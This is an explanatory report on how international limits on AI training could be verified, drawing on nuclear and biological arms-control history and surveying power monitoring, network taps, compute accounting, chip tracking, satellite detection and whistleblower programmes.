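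Because of long-standing suspicions, the IAEA's member states asked it to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anything was missing from the lists of facilities and nuclear material. Acting on a tip, the inspectors had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a corrugated-metal building, took samples in and around it, and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. No one had, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for nuclear tests, and the inspectors' account does not mention the shafts.

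They noticed that the U-235 accounts for the two enrichment plants did not balance. They thought faulty records might be the cause, because managers had put little value on depleted uranium and had no formal programme for checking how they measured it.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Officials had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before. De Klerk had reportedly kept quiet until then partly because he feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

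The inspectors then had to reconstruct the programme's history, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes. They examined thousands of operating records from the plant that had made the bomb uranium. Some went back to the 1970s, though inspection agreements require states to keep such records for only five years. The inspectors used the plant's shutdowns, chemical losses and other data to work out how much bomb uranium it could have made, and their result was consistent with the declaration. They audited transfers of uranium to and from the arms company, and compared identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the builders' logbooks. In July 1993 they watched the South Africans fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

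Some of the history could not be reconstructed. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had received, because staff considered it ordinary metal, and nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device. The IAEA therefore worded its findings cautiously, saying it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant had made no more bomb uranium than South Africa had declared, and that there was "no indication" that any sensitive weapon parts remained usable.

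The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that it took 19 years from South Africa's first declaration until the IAEA, in its statement for 2010, included the country among those with no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. By then the absence of a South African bomb was close to common knowledge, because the inspectors had published their findings and the government had given them a standing invitation to visit any site linked to the old programme. But South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs and wanted the world to believe it, so it was more helpful than a rival still weighing whether to cheat would be.

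### A biological programme that nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. Harack and colleagues give two reasons. The great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously, because they considered germs less useful in war than nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also have had to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets, because defensive and offensive research are so alike.

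The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Western governments learned much more about the programme when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

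The United States had announced in 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union had no inspections to check this. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement. He may have been trying to excuse his own work, but if his account is accurate, the American decision did not reassure the people it might have influenced. The convention had created common knowledge of what states had promised, but not of whether they were complying.

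### Counting missiles and measuring explosions

American and Soviet arms treaties before the INF Treaty relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. That treaty added inspectors on the ground. Each side declared its missiles, and the other side's inspectors counted them and watched their destruction. The inspectors could then return to former missile sites at short notice, and they monitored the output of a factory where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the two countries had destroyed every missile the treaty covered by 1 June 1991, three years after it came into force.

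The destruction came close to being common knowledge, because officers from both countries had watched it together. It was less clear whether the declarations were complete. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. A newspaper article of February 1988, in the same file as Nitze's speech, reported that Pentagon leaders had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his own estimate. Some officials feared that the treaty would leave Moscow with a secret missile force.

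A total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single missile of a forbidden type would have proved a violation. Nitze said a planned treaty on long-range weapons would need inspections of suspicious sites and closer monitoring of factories, because it would limit the weapons instead of banning them.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020) while the ban was still in force, which left the treaty open to violation. According to *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017), American officials believed that Russia had been violating it since at least 2014. The United States withdrew in 2019.

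The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how to measure nuclear tests that both had detected. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the shaking they caused, which depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test seemed larger than it was to anyone who judged it by American tests. For example, if seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive force and the rock adds 0.3, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 377.

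In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its nuclear test site. The Soviet team measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and the American team measured one near Semipalatinsk in September. One method used a cable in a hole next to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Distant seismic stations also recorded both explosions, which gave the two governments shared data for correcting their seismic estimates.

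The experiment gave both countries common knowledge of how well the measuring methods worked, though it did not show that either had always kept to the limit. In 1990 they agreed on new inspection rules and brought the treaty into force, 16 years after signing it. By 1991 on-site inspections had become a regular feature of arms control, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991). The United States and China could run a similar experiment on a data centre before agreeing on any limit, and learn together which claims they can check with their instruments.

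### What carries over to AI

The distinction between correctness and completeness also applies to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which follows Nitze's approach of concentrating on violations large enough to matter.

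Inspectors could also account for chips as they do for uranium, but small gaps in the records would be a problem for chips too. If a country's records covered 99 per cent of its 3 million advanced chips, the 30,000 unrecorded chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

Physical traces are a weaker guide to AI training than to nuclear work. Uranium work leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can find on a wiped surface years later. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other job in a data centre, and it leaves nothing comparable to collect once it is over. Inspectors would depend more on records, which a state can forge, and on people, who may be afraid to talk.

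The results of a training run are also easy to copy. Uranium is not, so inspectors in South Africa could compare the amount that went into the bombs with the amount that came back. A trained model is a file, and a state that deletes it in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere. Nitze argued that hidden missiles would lose their value without tests, crews and bases. A hidden model would keep its abilities as long as the file existed, though its owner would still need chips to run it.

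The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how long a project takes. South Africa approved a weapons programme in 1974 and took five years to complete its first device, whereas a large training run can take three months. Inspectors with an 80 per cent yearly chance of finding a project would have only a 33 per cent chance of finding it within those three months, and other governments would then have no time left to respond. An agreement could lengthen the breakout time by covering slower steps, such as making chips and building data centres. If it left large clusters running and restricted only their use, a state could start a forbidden run almost at once.

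Harack and colleagues mention a pessimistic reading of this history, that no agreement has ever significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. The INF Treaty fits that reading. Nitze expected NATO to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after giving up its missiles, so a few hidden SS-20s would have changed little. A state that held back from superintelligence might have no such fallback, as Hunter Ash argued.

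## Checking what known AI chips are doing

A training run leaves little evidence after it ends, so inspectors have to monitor the chips during the run or secure records to examine later. Both methods work only for chips that a state has declared.

The main claim to check about declared chips is that nobody is using them to train a forbidden model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, the owner can support this claim by showing either that the chips could not take part in a large training run or that they were used for other work.

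The easiest way to verify what known AI chips are doing is to switch them off, but this also stops any useful work, so Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies and periods of transition.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once to count the chips, install cameras to make sure that none leave, and check how the cables connect them. This would show only what a site is able to do. To find out what it is doing, they could read the code that the chips are running, which needs little new technology. However, the code and the models are among the most sensitive secrets a government may have, and many governments would refuse this access. Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often substitute for technology. Much of the research on sensors and other devices is meant to let inspectors learn nearly as much with less access.

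Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work rely on people. The other three layers are security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and physical sensors such as power meters. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest. The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

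### Telling training from inference by power draw

During training, chips repeatedly run data through the model, work out how each parameter should change, and then make the changes. Inference involves only the first step. While changing the parameters, a chip spends much of its time waiting for its memory, so its power draw briefly drops. A sensor on the power cable can detect these repeated drops.

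Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from some of the recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Chips also measure their own power use, and another team reached about 98 per cent accuracy with those readings. But the owner's software collects the readings and could forge them, whereas inspectors can use their own probe.

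Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of them, including disguises it had not learned from, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would stretch a three-month run to between four and ten months, so even an imperfect sensor can give inspectors more time.

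A detector that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by recording only the work the owner had declared and flagging anything that looks different. On a test day with one H200, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, a cluster of 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raised alarms together, as would happen in a large training run. However, a harmless software change might also affect many chips at once.

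Kimpson also reports that if the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, so inspectors will notice that something is wrong. But if the recordings have other faults, or the owner has tampered with them, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign of a problem. Testing the monitor on work that inspectors know to be training exposes some of these failures, but not all. The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than any leading model, and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor.

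One meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually go through the cycle in step, so the site's total power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated such a meter. Over a day of observation, the most successful disguise escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A disguise that works one day may keep working, so observing for more days may add little. Because the meter detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar rhythm would trigger a detection too.

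### Slow connections between groups of chips

Inspectors could limit what chips can do together instead of monitoring what they do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

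Suppose that a group writes 100,000 words a second for its customers, at six bytes a word. That comes to about 5 megabits a second, so a 10-megabit connection is enough. To train a model with 100 billion parameters, the group would have to exchange a correction for each parameter with the other groups. At two bytes each, one exchange would take

(100 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 10 million bits a second = 160,000 seconds,

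or about 44 hours, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges.

This would take only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors could check it with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. It would restrict some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and would work less well if developers found ways to train with less communication.

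It also works better with a high limit on training than with a low one. At typical speeds for long runs, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴, the size at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training. Under that draft, inspectors would still have to check what the chips within each group were doing.

### Records that the owner cannot rewrite

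Inspectors could learn more from a log of everything the chips have done than from a power meter, as long as the owner could not alter the log later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a system that uses hashes to prevent such alterations. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. An owner who hands over the hash of a file has therefore committed to the file's contents without revealing them.

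The system would work as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits between the chips and the outside world. It calculates hashes of everything that passes and sends them to both the owner and the inspectors.
2. The owner keeps the traffic itself, with a log of which job each part belongs to.
3. At any later time, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site.
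4. Each side has its own computer there. Both check the data against the hashes, then repeat the calculation that the log describes.
5. If both computers reach the same verdict, the system sends it to both sides. When everything matches, it need only list the hashes that passed.

The owner fails the test if the data are missing or do not match their hash. If the calculation gives a different answer, or the two computers get different results, the governments have to investigate.

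A single cable carries the verdict to a splitter, which sends it to both sides, so each knows what the other has received. That comes close to the shared event Lewis described. The splitter is two glass fibres fused together, simple enough for both sides to examine under a microscope. The taps are more complicated, and guards or cameras would have to make sure nobody bypassed or replaced them.

Much of the technology for network taps is already on sale. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points to devices on stock-trading networks that can process traffic at 800 gigabits a second. It is less clear what secret work would still be possible depending on where the taps were placed. A related design, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would show that a cluster had done only the work its owner declared,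 but leaves open how to check whether that work was allowed.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 32,000 H100s, worth about $1 billion at 2025 prices, this would mean less than $100 million, or ideally less than $10 million. No one has yet shown that a working system could meet these targets.

### Repeating a random sample

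Inspectors could not afford to repeat all the work in a large data centre, but they don't need to. Suppose that they divide the log into segments and repeat a random 1 per cent of them, and that the owner has falsified 300. Each false segment has a 99 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 300 do is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one false segment. The result depends on how many segments are false and hardly at all on how long the log is:

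| False segments | Chance that a 1% sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If each segment covers one hour of one chip's work, a large training run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s fills about 690,000 segments. Inspectors who repeated one segment in 100,000 would have a 99.9 per cent chance of repeating at least one segment of that run. At a site with 10,000 chips, they would repeat about 216 segments every three months.

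These figures assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of missing all 300 in the first example rises from 5 to 22 per cent. If the owner has a disguise that always works, a larger sample doesn't help. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks among the unsolved problems.

Honest work can fail the test too, because two chips may add the same numbers in a different order, round them differently and get slightly different answers. Cankaya describes a system called Verde that gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the operations. Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches. The agreement would soon collapse if every mismatch counted as cheating, but the checks would deter nobody if governments could dismiss any mismatch as a fault. Cankaya therefore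 wants governments to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Repeating a sample of the chips' work can also help detect forbidden AI research done by a finished model. Power readings can't distinguish this research from other inference. Scher suggests using programs to search models' prompts and answers for signs of it. The isolated computers in Cankaya's system could run this search on the sampled work.

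Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it, could eventually replace some of this. Three French researchers, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cankaya is more cautious, treating the method as a replacement for the isolated computers if it matures.

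### Accounting for every chip-hour

A log may be accurate but incomplete. Inspectors can check for omissions through compute accounting, which compares the work described in the log with the work the chips had time to do, much as nuclear inspectors compare the uranium entering and leaving a plant. The owner has to show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 690,000 of them, or 3.2 per cent, so the owner would have to account for nearly 97 per cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run. A country with 3 million of these chips would have to account for 99.99 per cent of their time. Slow connections between sites would help, because they would make it harder to combine unexplained hours at different sites into one run.

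The accounts will also contain innocent gaps. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more than the training requires. Inspectors also have to estimate how efficiently each job should have run, and any error leaves some time unexplained.

Power meters could independently check the total amount of computing, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tightly power readings can bound that total when the owner is trying to hide some of the computing. The answer depends partly on what else the inspectors know about the site.

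### Reports signed by the chip

Inspectors would need much less equipment if they could rely on the chips to report what they had done. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software or model it has loaded, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Some recent chips can do this and also offer confidential computing, which isolates a job so that other people with access to the machine cannot read its data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this approach as useful for some checks now, but unlikely to be secure against every state.

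A government would also have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed, made or modified. Cankaya gives two reasons to doubt that it could. Researchers have altered a chip during manufacture by changing only the distribution of chemicals in the silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. And specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Cankaya therefore recommends that each side bring its own computers and that the two sides jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters.

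Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They favour placing a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip was doing or stop it from joining a large training run. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought building the same functions into AI chips themselves would be more secure but might take three to five years. If the boxes were tamper-proof, inspectors would not have to know where the chips were.

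Experts disagree about whether rival states could do any of this. The UN board collected estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years, for production at scale, to "total impossibility".

### How soon the checks could be ready

Three reports assess the whole range of methods:

| Report | What could start soon | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Visits, reading code, slow connections between groups of chips | Secure processors, and data centres that both sides trust |
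| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Secure chips, network taps, power sensors |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Agreements to pool resources or share knowledge and chips | Verification of rules about computing in data centres |

Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. They still conclude that states could verify rules about computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. States would have to install simple, specialised devices in their data centres and build a neutral data centre that both sides had checked. Detailed rules for AI-enabled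 weapons would still be hard to verify.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

All three reports are fairly optimistic about what a few years of work could achieve, but they are not independent, since Scher co-wrote the first and third and Miles Brundage co-wrote the second and third. None of them offers a technical method that is ready to verify a limit on training, without intrusive access, in a state determined to evade it.

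If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, then after a five-year delay, runs too small for MIRI's draft to monitor would produce models as capable as those from runs it bans today. If states waited for the new devices before starting an agreement, the devices might be installed at the wrong sites, unless the agreement also slowed research. States that started sooner would have to rely at first on visits, slow connections and idle chips.

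### The pilots of 2026

Two companies have begun to turn these designs into working systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking recorded work by repeating it. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* discusses whether to hash whole packets of network traffic or only the data inside them, a choice that any such system has to make.

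Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing a different combination of methods on two servers with eight H100s each. The servers belong to a government-funded research institute in Europe that uses its clusters for real work. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the project will test claims about where the chips are, how their owner uses them, and which model they have loaded. The institute's own red team, a group of experts whose job is to defeat the system, keeps its attack plans from Lucid. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to take 18 months.

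Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power readings with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That is a large margin for compute accounting, because at the site with 10,000 chips, 10 per cent of their time would be enough for about three training runs of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to combine such readings with other checks.

Neither company's announcement includes results. The published measurements come mainly from single chips and include negative findings, such as the silent failures that Kimpson found. Lucid cites Amodo's own assessment that the field has made good progress on the algorithms for repeating work, but not on securing the computers that would do it, installing taps reliably or protecting sites. Attacks on a complete system of this kind had not begun. Lucid says that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000,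 and that its own system is not good enough for a treaty.

Some Chinese researchers want similar tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues that rivals should build ways to check each other's AI without waiting for political trust. Dong proposes records that reveal any tampering and proofs that do not expose a model's parameters or data. The article is an opinion piece and does not describe a working system. Dong also argues that China cannot separate safety tests built around American companies' models from those companies' interests, and it might suspect a foreign network tap that it had no part in designing for the same reason. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to design the checks together. If Chinese experts could also attack a system like Lucid's, Beijing would have its own evidence of what the system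 can detect.

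## Finding hidden chips and secret research

Network taps and power meters at declared sites would not detect an undeclared data centre, or a small team looking for a way to build superintelligence with very few chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. They expect governments to be able to control monitored and newly made chips even if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first, because a smaller site has fewer staff, uses less power and looks more like other buildings. Yet the eight proposals focus on monitoring declared chips.

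### What a hidden cluster could do

The smallest site that inspectors must be able to find depends on how much computing its chips could do before the site is found. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a typical rate for chips working together on long runs.

| Hidden chips | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
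| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

In MIRI's draft agreement, monitoring starts at 10²² operations and the ban at 10²⁴, and owners of up to 16 chips don't have to register them. The last column uses a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of the computing xAI used to train Grok 4, its leading model that year.

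Inspectors would have less than a month to find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips before it could break the ban. If governments wanted only to prevent another run the size of Grok 4's, inspectors would have five months to find 100,000 chips and four years to find 10,000. These times will shrink as algorithms improve. They also don't apply to AI research done with existing models, which needs no large training run.

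### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can follow new chips more easily than they can search a country for old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all of these processors. Inspectors stationed there could record every chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

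Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work no matter how small a cluster governments worry about, because inspectors would track each chip separately. Thieves might still take some chips in transit. A factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. If inspectors lost track of a known factory's output, governments could stop production there.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes how a chip could report its position. Servers in known places send the chip a signal, and it signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Chips already in use would also need new software or an added processor. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips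 to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to make many scattered sites work together.

If governments could track all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing, and inspectors would only have to find chips made before the agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, there are 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the untraced chips too, which would leave about a million unexplained. A million H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in two weeks. A million chips is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and nobody has evidence that one so large exists.

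Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the world's leading chips to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites, and a government could do much more.

Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for finding the rest. Governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would have two years to find all clusters of more than 16 chips. Nearly all these deadlines fall before a cluster of the given size could finish a banned training run. But the timetable depends on owners reporting their chips, and on sellers' records to identify those who don't. It would work well for law-abiding companies and universities, but a government running a secret project would not report its chips.

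The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" imagines the United States and China regulating AI together. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who helped with the plan, reports that the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The countries would check customer records and look for the high electricity demand of large data centres. The plan describes the goal as common knowledge of where all existing chips are.

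No search on this scale has tested the figure, and it is not the chance of finding a secret project. A state that wanted to cheat would choose which chips to leave out of its declaration, so the missing 1.5 per cent might all belong to one project. Out of 20.2 million chips, that is about 300,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in seven weeks.

### Chips smuggled into China

American export controls have already tested how well a government can track chips, and many chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Scher and colleagues earlier estimated a similar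 range, 100,000 to a million H100s.

The individual cases are much smaller. In one, reported by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), a smuggler handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. In another, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, or nearly 8,000 chips at the same price. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, probably a few hundred chips. Investigators can use records like these to find smuggling routes, but they have to guess how much of the traffic they are seeing.

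Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had also secretly tracked AI shipments to see whether they ended up in China.

Beijing may know about smuggled chips that are hidden from Washington. Many may be doing ordinary commercial work, and their owners might declare them if the Chinese government promised not to punish anyone. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to those who move them to monitored sites. China would have to admit to holding a large stock of chips that American law had forbidden it to buy. It would have little reason to do so unless Washington treated the admission as compliance rather than as grounds for new sanctions.

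### Heat, power and satellite images

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the site would need large cooling towers, though the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would look odd in a satellite image.

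A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to show how small a site the program can detect. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but no one in the test was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state was trying to conceal it, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

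Electricity records can narrow the search, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most shops and offices use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. A site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

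These methods also differ in whether they need the rival's cooperation. A government can photograph a rival's territory from space without asking. But it needs access to the rival's airspace to take closer pictures from an aircraft, and help from the rival's power companies to read their records. A state that was hiding something could refuse both.

Satellite detection is therefore reasonably well suited to enforcing a limit near 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A single site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can find, would need four years for a run of that size. The same site would break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in three days. Under that limit, inspectors would have to rely on records and people to find most of the sites that could break it.

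### Inspecting a suspected site

Inspectors inside a building can easily tell whether it is a data centre. MIRI's draft therefore lets a state request a challenge inspection when it has credible information about a site in another state. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country, so they can confirm a suspicion about a particular site but can't replace a wider search. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the possibilities to 100 buildings, one of which contained a secret project, 20 inspections chosen at random would have only a one in five chance of including it.

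Each inspection also needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other government would still not know what was in the building. The limit and the veto protect states from harassment, and negotiators might insist on both, but both make the inspections less useful against a state that is cheating.

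### People who might talk

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. Scher and colleagues want states to offer these people asylum, safe travel, anonymous ways to report and protection for their families. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters as small as 16 chips. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about whistleblowers when the team is small and loyal.

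Suppose that everyone who knows about a project has the same small chance of reporting it in a given year, and that each decides independently. If the chance is q and n people know, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| People who know | Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.05% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, so the middle row is a rough guide to a project that trains a leading model. Builders and suppliers would add to that number, but many of them wouldn't know what the site was for. The figures in both columns are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show that choosing loyal staff could matter as much as having fewer of them. A cluster of 16 chips might need only a handful of people, so the high rating from Scher and colleagues is hard to accept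 for clusters that small.

Inspectors could also interview people who had not come forward. Two employees might give different accounts of where some chips went, or a technician might mention a building that the declaration left out. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews are less useful the better people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

Espionage can reach places that inspectors and satellites can't, such as the inside of a military base, and it doesn't require the other government's consent. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to continue their own intelligence gathering under an agreement, because neither would rely entirely on an international body. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but might miss a small one.

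### Keeping track of researchers

A few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research that MIRI's draft would ban, so finding every chip would not be enough. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers as well. They argue this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

They base the lower figure on the lists of contributors that six developers published with their models, which contain 2,708 names. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimate that the leading firms have about 5,000 researchers. Perhaps only hundreds of people are essential to building a leading model. David Luan, then head of an Amazon laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power to build one.

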